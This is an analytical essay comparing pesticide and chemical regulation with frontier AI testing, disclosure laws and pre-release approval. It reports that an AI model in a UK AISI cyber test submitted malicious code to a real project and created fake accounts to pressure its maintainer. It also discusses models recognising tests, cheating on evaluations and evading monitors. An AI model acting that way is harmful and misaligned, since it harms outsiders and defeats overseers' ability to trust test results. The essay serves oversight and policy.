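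A screen can exaggerate one danger and miss another. EPA's *Technical Progress Report of the Implementation Plan for Probabilistic Ecological Assessments* (2000) described the agency's first-level screen for water as "protective, not predictive". The screen's exposure model assumed that 10 percent of the pesticide on a ten-hectare field would wash into a one-hectare pond two meters deep. If the field was treated with one kilogram per hectare, one of the ten kilograms applied would enter the pond's 20 million liters of water, giving about 50 micrograms per liter.

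Field monitoring generally found lower concentrations than the model had estimated, but occasionally found higher ones. The model could underestimate concentrations in the small, shallow pools where frogs breed. If the same kilogram washed into a pool of the same area but only half a meter deep, the concentration would be 200 micrograms per liter. The estimate could also be too low for a stream that collects runoff from several fields, or for a chemical that builds up from year to year. EPA also worried that relying on one species of water flea to test toxicity could miss the danger to other invertebrates, because some types of chemical affect species very differently.

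A safety margin compensates only for errors in the quantity it applies to. Assuming ten times the real exposure protects well against errors in the estimated dose. It protects much less if the test counts only deaths but the pesticide makes bees lose their way home, or if the laboratory tested the wrong species.

### Models that recognize a test

A chemical may break down faster in sunlight than in a laboratory tank, but testers can measure that difference and allow for it. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which a chemical cannot do. The model's good behavior in the first tier would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

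Some of the best recent evidence on missed hazards comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine cyber evaluation on July 28, 2026. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

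Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

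The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

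The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four of the edits, it was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

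This case is the closest parallel to the bees for staged testing. A list of questions about right and wrong takes little effort to run, and Mythos 5 could have done well on one. The problem appeared during the long, difficult task. If good answers had exempted the model from that task, nobody would have found the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

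The problem appeared much less in Anthropic's newer models, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

A model's attack rate in real use could be much higher than its rate in testing. Suppose a model attacks in one of 100 test runs and suspects a test in 90 of those runs. If suspicion always stops it from attacking, the attack came from the ten runs in which it suspected nothing, and its attack rate in real use could be 10 percent. If suspicion makes no difference, the same test score implies a rate of 1 percent.

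A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether it suspects a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it described it as a test of behavior 45 percent of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea on its own. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it believed that nobody could be hurt, in which case 32 percent is too high an estimate for real use. But the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and such beliefs can be wrong, since Mythos 5 had dismissed a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model has called the setting a simulation.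 EPA builds the same sort of caution into its first tier.

### Tests that demand too little

A model can also pass a screen because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Trying to bring it out with better prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation. Weak elicitation can miss a hazard, as can a feeding study that ends too soon.

Computing power is an important part of this effort, and testers usually cap how much an AI agent may use on a task. In 2026 AISI reported that raising those caps changed the measured capability of models, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. In a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks.

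Suppose a rule requires further testing of any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. If a model completes 45 percent under a low spending cap and 60 percent under a higher one, whether it gets further testing depends on how much the tester was willing to spend, and a well-funded attacker can spend more. The rule would have to set the budget as well as the score, or require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. Either approach makes the first tier more expensive, which weakens the main reason for having one.

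A high score can mislead as well. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it lacks, so testers need to read at least some of the transcripts before they trust the score.

### Finding what the screen missed

A conservative first tier would test models with generous computing budgets and no safeguards, and would count ambiguous behavior against them. These measures address weak elicitation fairly well but do little about a model that recognizes the test, which requires more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that produced test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use.

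More realistic tests can also be more dangerous, as AISI's accident showed. Live internet access made its tests more realistic but exposed real people to the model, and AISI no longer allows it by default. Pesticide field trials pose the same problem, which is why American law limits their acreage.

Testers can also check the screen itself. Levine and colleagues note that European regulators use higher-tier pesticide studies partly to verify that the lower tiers are protective enough. This works best if testers run the full tests on a random sample of the products that passed the screen.

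In the example, 670 products passed the screen, including five hazards. If the regulator audited the screen by giving a random tenth of these products the second test, it would have a 34 percent chance of catching at least one hazard. If the screen was much worse than everyone believed and had missed 20 of the 50 hazards, that chance would be 81 percent. The audit is therefore a reasonably good way to discover that the screen does not work, though it is unlikely to find a particular dangerous product. The regulator would also get about seven false alarms, so it would have to examine each alarm closely before concluding that the screen had failed.

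There are too few frontier models to sample only one in ten. A regulator might need to select one in two or three, and the sample should include models whose developers would otherwise skip the expensive tests because the models seemed no more capable than earlier ones. Developers should not know which models will be selected until the screening results are in.

Monitoring models in use can find problems too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 300 test runs will probably miss it, but a million tasks for customers will produce about 100 cases. Fisher and colleagues want similar monitoring for pesticides, with surveys of both managed and wild pollinators after approval. They also report that the US Geological Survey planned to scale back its pesticide monitoring, which would make such checks harder.

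Searching records of use is a screening problem, because nobody can read them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation organization.

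Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to test the search well. A search that missed 30 percent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

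The model's own account can also mislead a reviewer who relies on it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Monitoring should therefore include records that do not depend on the model's explanations, such as network traffic logs. Unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security team in July.

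## Who has to prove safety

No set of tests removes all doubt about a product, so a law on safety also has to settle who loses when doubt remains. People usually speak of the burden of proof as a single thing, but it covers three separate burdens:

1. **Producing data.** Someone has to pay for the studies and hand over the results.
2. **Persuading the decision-maker.** Either the company has to convince officials that the product is acceptable, or officials have to make the case that it is not.
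3. **Bearing the doubt.** If the evidence is inconclusive, either the company goes without sales or the public goes without protection.

Suppose a company's 28-day study of a solvent finds slightly enlarged livers in a few rats, and toxicologists disagree about whether this matters. The same study, at the same cost, would keep the solvent off the market for now if the company had to show that it was acceptable, but not if the regulator had to show that it was harmful.

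### Pesticides and REACH

Under FIFRA, the company carries all three burdens before it sells anything. It supplies the studies. EPA must then conclude that the product meets the law's safety standard, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about the weedkiller Roundup. If EPA can't reach that conclusion, the company can't sell the product.

After registration, the company must still answer EPA's demands for data and report, without being asked, any new evidence of unreasonable adverse effects. If EPA tries to cancel a registration and the company asks for a hearing, EPA's hearing rules require the side that wants cancellation to present its case first, but the company still has the ultimate burden of persuasion.

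Once a pesticide is on sale, however, the public bears the risk if its safety is in doubt. EPA has to start the cancellation case, and the company can normally keep selling until the case ends, unless EPA suspends the product to prevent an imminent hazard. As the stalled hormone program showed, years can pass before EPA even asks for the next study.

Under REACH, by contrast, the "no data, no market" rule requires a company to produce data, but the company doesn't have to persuade an official that an ordinary substance is safe. To restrict the substance later, ECHA or a member state must prepare a case that it poses an unacceptable risk. For a substance on the list that requires authorization, the company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Companies therefore have to justify a use only when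 officials already have strong evidence of a hazard.

### TSCA's testing dilemma

For chemicals already on the market, the original TSCA placed most of the burden on EPA. EPA could require a test only if it found that existing information was insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large quantities of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. If a chemical did not meet the quantity condition, EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests to determine whether the chemical was dangerous.

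EPA could order tests without first proving that a chemical was dangerous. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, the court accepted a lower probability of harm for ordering tests than for regulating a chemical, because Congress wanted EPA to study chemicals about which too little was known. EPA still needed more than a "mere hunch" to order them.

The procedure for requiring a test added to the difficulty. In a 1990 appeals ruling, Judge Garwood explained that EPA first had to go through formal rulemaking, which generally means publishing a proposal and considering comments. A committee of federal agencies could recommend chemicals for priority testing, and EPA then had a year to respond, but it could do so by publishing its reasons for not starting a rule.

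The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reports that for decades EPA managed to collect test data for only a few chemicals, and in some years for none. In *TSCA Chemical Safety*, Bergeson and Engler (2026) cite a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, and count EPA's limited power to compel testing among the old law's most debilitating flaws.

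The 2016 amendments kept the old route but also let EPA demand tests by order, without a rulemaking and without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. EPA can do this when it needs the information for one of the purposes listed in its *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, such as reviewing a new chemical or evaluating the risk of an existing one.

A dispute over the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane shows how much this changed. EPA had ordered a study of long-term toxicity in birds, and an industry group argued that EPA first had to show that birds encountered the solvent at potentially toxic levels. According to the National Law Review, a court rejected this argument because EPA needed the study to complete its risk evaluation. But the court also found that EPA had not provided the required substantial evidence that it had considered the costs of the test methods and the availability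 of laboratories and staff.

In March 2022, EPA announced orders for data on eight chemicals, only its third use of the new power in almost six years (EPA 2022). A company that makes an existing chemical must produce data once EPA asks for them, and it can usually keep selling the chemical in the meantime. For a new chemical, uncertainty now counts against the company, because EPA must restrict or prohibit production if it finds that the information is insufficient.

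In 2026, Congress considered moving some of this burden back. Under current law, EPA evaluates a chemical in intended, known or reasonably foreseen circumstances. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would count a foreseen use only if it were "more likely than not". If EPA thought there was a 40 percent chance that people would use a factory degreaser in home workshops, it would have to leave that use out of its evaluation, however serious the harm might be.

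Under other parts of the draft, EPA could require only technologically achievable test methods, would have to consider alternatives to animal tests, and would have to put its safety determinations on new chemicals in writing (Hill Heat, 2026). The Senate draft came out in February (Borst, 2026, *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*). It focused more narrowly on EPA's review of new chemicals, according to JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*.

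### Why a company may prefer not to know

A company that can sell a chemical without testing it has a financial reason not to test. Suppose it expects to earn $10 million from the chemical, and a $200,000 study has a 20 percent chance of finding a hazard that would end sales. Running the study would cost the company $2.2 million on average, counting $200,000 for the study and $2 million in expected lost earnings. A clean result would gain it little, because it could sell the chemical anyway.

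If the law forbids sales without the study, the same company will want to run it, because it can expect $7.8 million if it tests and earns nothing if it doesn't.

The threat of lawsuits can also make testing worthwhile. Suppose the company would owe $30 million in damages if it sold a hazardous chemical and outsiders later traced the harm to it. If the chemical had a 20 percent chance of being hazardous and outsiders had a 30 percent chance of tracing the harm, the company's expected damages from selling it untested would be $1.8 million, less than the $2.2 million cost of testing. If the chance of tracing the harm were 40 percent, expected damages would rise to $2.4 million and testing would be cheaper. Lawsuits are therefore least likely to make companies look for harm that is hard to trace because it takes decades to appear or has many possible causes.

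If the law doesn't also require tests, a duty to report bad results can give companies another reason to avoid testing, because a company that runs no studies has nothing to report. FIFRA avoids this problem by requiring both the studies and the reports.

### What AI laws require

Several jurisdictions now require developers of frontier models to produce information, but developers rarely have to persuade an official before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the EU AI Act with American state bills and finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and which developers to cover.

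Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, but it decides for itself whether those risks are acceptable. It must make an initial incident report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health.

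Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

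New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

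None of these laws makes a developer wait for official permission to release a model. The table compares them with the rules for chemicals:

| Rules | Who produces data | Who has to persuade | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFRA, new pesticide | Company | Company | No sale |
| REACH, ordinary substance | Company | Authorities, to restrict it | Sale continues |
| TSCA of 1976, existing chemical | Company, if EPA could justify a rule | EPA, to restrict it | Sale continued |
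| TSCA since 2016, new chemical | Company, with no fixed set of tests | EPA must make a finding either way | EPA restricts or prohibits production |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Developer | Commission, to restrict it | Release goes ahead |
| State AI laws | Developer, which largely chooses the tests | Nobody before release | Release goes ahead |

In this respect, the AI laws resemble REACH more than FIFRA. Their data requirements are weaker than REACH's, because REACH specifies the tests that every company in a tonnage band must run.

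A disclosure law can still change what developers do. Customers, investors and rival companies can read the frameworks, and California can fine a developer for breaking its own. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise little. The state can enforce a commitment to run a laboratory trial whenever a model scores above 80 percent on a certain task, but it can hardly enforce a commitment to "consider further testing". An approval law avoids this problem because the regulator writes the standard.

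### Federal testing in 2026

The US federal government began a larger program of pre-release testing in 2026, but participation is voluntary. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that on May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did not say what controls might follow a bad result. At the time, the White House was considering an order that would require AI models to be approved before deployment.

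The order that President Trump signed on June 2 did not include that requirement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

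This program has a capability threshold but no trigger in the pesticide-law sense, because crossing the threshold does not oblige the developer to submit the model, run another test or delay its release. Outsiders also know little about how the program works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the details were settled, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published them by September 10. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

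Some members of Congress want binding rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would create requirements for frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives then published the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, an approach close to that of the state laws.

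Senate negotiators discussed going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

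A power to block releases is weaker than requiring developers to get permission. Suppose government testers need 60 days to evaluate a model, but the developer plans to release it after 30. If officials can only block releases, the release goes ahead unless they can already justify stopping it. If the developer needs permission, it has to wait for the results. TSCA's old default had the same weakness, because companies could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA acted to stop them.

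### Objections to putting the burden on developers

One argument for making developers prove safety is that they have the model's weights, its training records and versions without safeguards, so they can usually produce better evidence than outsiders at lower cost. Developers also profit from the release and decide how much to spend on testing. If they cannot sell the model until the evidence is adequate, they have a strong reason to fund good tests and finish them quickly.

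OpenAI has supported part of this case. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate could require officials to approve the results, as under FIFRA, or only require the developer to complete certain tests, which would be closer to REACH.

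The manufacturer of an insecticide does not have to prove the product safe, only to show that it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects" in the uses on its label. Critics are right that nobody can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, but regulators could require a developer to support a similarly limited claim, such as that a model available to the public with its safeguards on does not significantly help novices make a biological weapon.

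The label works partly because federal law also binds the user. In a separate opinion in *Durnell*, Justice Clarence Thomas complained that the law reaches even people who use pesticides in their own backyards. An AI developer can enforce some limits itself by monitoring customers and closing accounts, which a pesticide company can't do on a farm. The developer loses that control if it releases the model's weights. For an open-weight model, the claim the developer has to support should therefore cover what people could do after removing the safeguards.

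Limited claims do not fully answer the objection, because they cover only dangers that someone has thought to name. Pesticide testing has the same gap, as the case of wild bees showed, but a general-purpose model has far more uses in which an unexpected danger could appear. Requiring permission would ensure that somebody examined the known dangers before release, but it would not close this gap.

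Another objection is that "safe enough" has no agreed meaning for AI. FIFRA's standard, which weighs risks against benefits, is also imprecise as written. EPA's data tables, test methods and levels of concern make it more precise, but they leave gaps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in *Durnell*, pointed out that EPA had never issued regulations on when a label needs a cancer warning. The majority disagreed that the lack of such regulations left cancer warnings outside EPA's label rules.

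Congress could pass a general standard for AI and let an agency set the details, but until the agency did so, developers would not know what evidence was enough. Setting the details would be harder than it was for pesticides because AI has no equivalent of the risk quotient. Starting with a few named harms and published tests would give developers a clearer target than a general duty to show that a model is safe.

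Thomas also raised the concern that licensing protects large, established companies, and cited FIFRA as a perfect example. He called the cost of EPA registration a "formidable barrier to entry" for companies that can't commission scientific studies. FIFRA's data-sharing rules lower this barrier for companies that copy an existing pesticide, but they do much less for a newcomer with a new molecule, and a new frontier developer is closer to that position.

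The cost of training a frontier AI model is probably a much larger barrier than the cost of testing it. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, training would cost about $140 million, and a $5 million set of tests would add less than 4 percent. Delay could harm competition more than the cost of testing. A two-month review might be a nuisance for a company with several models on sale, but it could ruin a newcomer that depends on one. Fixed review deadlines would help, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

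### How approval affects later lawsuits

Approval also affects who pays if the regulator is wrong. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. He sued Monsanto in a Missouri state court in 2019. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, the jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence but agreed that Monsanto should have warned him about cancer. The jury awarded him $1.25 million.

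EPA repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. It kept that view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union also disagreed with that classification. In 2022, a federal appeals court vacated EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the approved label stayed in force.

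On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. FIFRA bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion reached its result in three steps:

1. EPA must decide before registration that a label contains every warning needed to protect health.
2. The company must then use the approved label unless EPA approves or requires a change.
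3. A jury verdict that the label needed a cancer warning would impose a different requirement, so federal law overrides it.

Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that FIFRA already forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings. In their view, Missouri law imposed the same duty, and EPA's approval of a label created no new requirement that could displace that law. Jackson wrote that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy. The majority answered that EPA can demand new data, change a label or cancel a registration, and that anyone can petition it to do so.

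WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* reports that experts expected a win for Monsanto to significantly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of pending cases. The ruling also removes part of the financial pressure to investigate an approved product. In the earlier example, a 40 percent chance of paying $30 million in damages made testing worthwhile. If the approved label rules out those damages, the company again saves money by not testing, unless EPA orders a study.

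The holding covers only legal claims that would require a different label, and states can still ban a pesticide altogether. Kavanaugh also relied on EPA's specific judgment about cancer warnings, not on registration alone. He distinguished an earlier case, in which farmers could sue over claims about how well a pesticide worked, on the ground that EPA had not reviewed those claims.

*Durnell* does not protect AI developers, because it interprets a clause in FIFRA. States do not approve models under their AI laws, and testing under the 2026 executive order does not give a developer official clearance. But the Senate draft that Stan described would let the government block models and would override state AI laws. If Congress creates an approval system, it will have to decide whether approval bars lawsuits.

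A developer that has met a demanding federal standard has a fair argument that a state jury should not impose a conflicting one. That argument is much weaker for dangers the regulator never examined. If officials approve a model after testing whether it can help make biological weapons, their approval is little evidence that it won't give dangerous medical advice. A statute could bar lawsuits only where they would contradict a specific finding by the regulator, and only if the developer had disclosed all its relevant test results. Developers would remain liable for other harms, which would give them a reason to look for dangers beyond the required tests.

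## Testing by the developer and checks on the evidence

A company that has to supply safety data usually also chooses the laboratory, pays for the work and sees the results first, so it may be tempted to skew them. Chemical regulators have added several safeguards against this, mostly after finding that it had happened. AI developers have even more freedom, because they run most of the tests themselves and can often keep the raw results private.

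### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 percent of all tests in the country's private laboratories.

Many of the studies were worthless. An assistant toxicologist later testified that wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats, and that technicians could not tell the wild rats from escaped laboratory ones. Some dead rats decomposed too much for anyone to examine their tissues. Staff replaced others with live animals and did not record the change. A manager made up body weights for a report when nobody had measured them.

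Customers could also influence what IBT wrote. In 1975 IBT sent its largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, a draft report on PCBs, chemicals used to insulate electrical equipment. The draft called one of them "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write instead that the chemical "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

The Food and Drug Administration noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976. By then, EPA had registered some pesticides using IBT's false data, and many of these products later needed lengthy retesting. In 1983 a federal court convicted three people who had run IBT's work of mail fraud and of lying to the government. IBT's finished reports looked rigorous, so an official who read only the reports was unlikely to catch the fraud.

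### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with rules on Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. EPA adopted similar rules in 1983. The current version for pesticides, EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), covers the problems at IBT fairly directly:

- **Protocol.** The laboratory needs an approved written plan of the study's aims and methods, and the study director must sign and explain any change. IBT had described studies as lasting 24 months although many of the animals had spent much less time in them.
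- **Raw data.** Staff record each measurement promptly, with a date and signature. If they correct an entry, the original must stay readable. This makes it harder to invent body weights afterward.
- **Quality assurance.** People who have no part in the study inspect it while it is running and report problems to management.
- **Archive.** For a study that supports a registration, the raw data must generally survive as long as the company holds that registration.
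- **Inspection.** Government inspectors may enter the laboratory and examine its records. If a laboratory refuses, EPA will not rely on its data.

These rules let an inspector trace a number in the final report back to a specific rat and day, but they do not ensure that the study was worth doing. A laboratory could follow every rule when running a short test on adult honeybees, even if the test could not detect harm to a colony.

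Enforcing the rules also requires inspections. The Government Accountability Office examined fiscal years 2009 to 2013 and found that EPA inspected few of the laboratories that test pesticides and had trouble choosing which ones to visit. It recommended that EPA find out why its database of laboratories was incomplete, share inspection plans with the FDA, and consider charging fees to pay for inspections. Both agencies agreed with the recommendations.

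### Studies that never reached the regulator

Good Laboratory Practice helps regulators judge the studies they receive, but a company can still mislead them by leaving a study out. *What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes a 2001 study of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of the weedkiller glyphosate. The chemical affected how much young rats moved, but the sponsor, Syngenta, never submitted the study to the European authorities.

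*Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes how the two researchers then looked for other cases, concentrating on tests of harm to the developing brain. In these tests, a laboratory doses female rats through pregnancy and nursing, then examines their offspring's brains, movement, learning and reaction to sudden noise. EU law does not require this test for every pesticide, but a company that has run one must include the results in its dossier or justify leaving them out.

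Mie and Rudén found 35 such studies that companies had submitted to EPA and for which they could also examine the EU dossier. Nine of the studies, or 26 percent, were missing from the dossier, and the researchers could not find a justification for any of the omissions. Three of the missing studies affected European decisions once officials obtained them, and four others could plausibly do so. One made no difference, and too little was known about the last to judge its effect.

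Missing studies can affect a safety assessment, as they did for the insecticide abamectin. Syngenta sponsored brain studies of it in 2005 and 2007, but neither was in the dossier for the original EU approval or in the 2016 renewal dossier, which five other companies submitted. Austrian officials eventually asked Syngenta for the studies and used them to lower the safe dose for people. Exposure from some earlier uses, such as on apples, may now exceed that dose.

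The abamectin renewal also shows why it is hard to assign blame. The applicants were not the company that had paid for the studies, and Mie and Rudén could not determine whether a sponsor had failed to tell an applicant about a study or an applicant had left it out. The count also does not prove that companies chose unfavorable studies to withhold. But the comparison may well understate the problem, because it could not detect studies withheld from both authorities.

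Selective reporting can hide harm even if every submitted study is honest. Suppose a pesticide causes subtle harm that a single rat study has a 60 percent chance of detecting. If the company runs one study, it has a 40 percent chance of a clean result. If it runs three and submits only the most favorable, that chance rises to 78 percent.

The EU now makes it harder for companies to leave studies out of their applications. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition on glyphosate that objected, among other things, to officials' reliance on industry studies. The reform that followed, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, has applied since March 2021. A company must notify EFSA of any study it commissions to support an application before the work begins, and laboratories in the EU must also report the studies they carry out for this purpose. If the company leaves out a notified study without a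 good reason, its application is invalid. It can reapply with the study included, but officials wait six months before they start checking the new application.

All nine missing studies predate this rule, and it might not have applied to all of them. It covers studies meant to support an EU application, and a company might argue that a study ordered by EPA was only for the American market. Mie and Rudén suggest that European officials check their files against those of other countries and against laboratories' lists of studies. They also suggest that authorities, rather than companies, commission future studies. Laboratories would then no longer depend on manufacturers for their next contract, which would remove the kind of pressure Monsanto put on IBT.

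### Sharing tests and their costs

Under FIFRA's data compensation rules, a pesticide company can pay to rely on a rival's studies. AI developers could similarly share the cost of a test. Suppose five developers each pay $400,000 toward a $2 million set of 400 expert-written virology questions. A sixth developer could later pay a sixth of the cost, about $333,000, to use the test, and each of the first five would get about $67,000 back. Every developer would pay less, and regulators could compare six models on the same questions.

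Toxicology studies are easier to share than AI evaluations in one respect. An AI model may learn the answers if the questions get into its training data, whereas a molecule stays the same after its test is published. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 40 percent of the questions correctly, and a quarter of them have leaked with their answers. If it gets all the leaked ones right, it will score 55 percent instead of 40.

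In a test of dangerous knowledge, that error leads to more caution, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. It is more worrying in a test of safeguards. A model that would refuse only 60 percent of dangerous requests could score 70 percent if a quarter of the test questions had leaked and it had learned to refuse all of those. A developer could also cheat by training its model to refuse the test questions and little else.

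An independent organization could reduce this risk by holding the questions, running the test for each developer and collecting the fees. It could publish half the questions for outside experts to criticize and keep the other half secret. If a model scored 60 percent on 200 public questions and 45 percent on 200 equally hard secret ones, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 300 tries. The organization would still have to keep developers from recording the secret questions sent to their servers, and write new ones regularly.

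### What developers report

Developers publish test results in system cards, which vary a great deal in what they disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for question-based and similar automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The standard has six parts:

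1. what threat the test relates to, and what result would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability
2. how many questions it has and how the answers are graded
3. which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards on, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's ability
4. the model's average and best scores, with the uncertainty and the number of runs
5. how people performed on the test and who they were
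6. what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether it committed to that in advance

The sixth part also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones. This probably improved the test, but readers can compare the scores with earlier ones only if OpenAI documents the change well. A developer might also report scores only for a model with its safeguards on, which would hide what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

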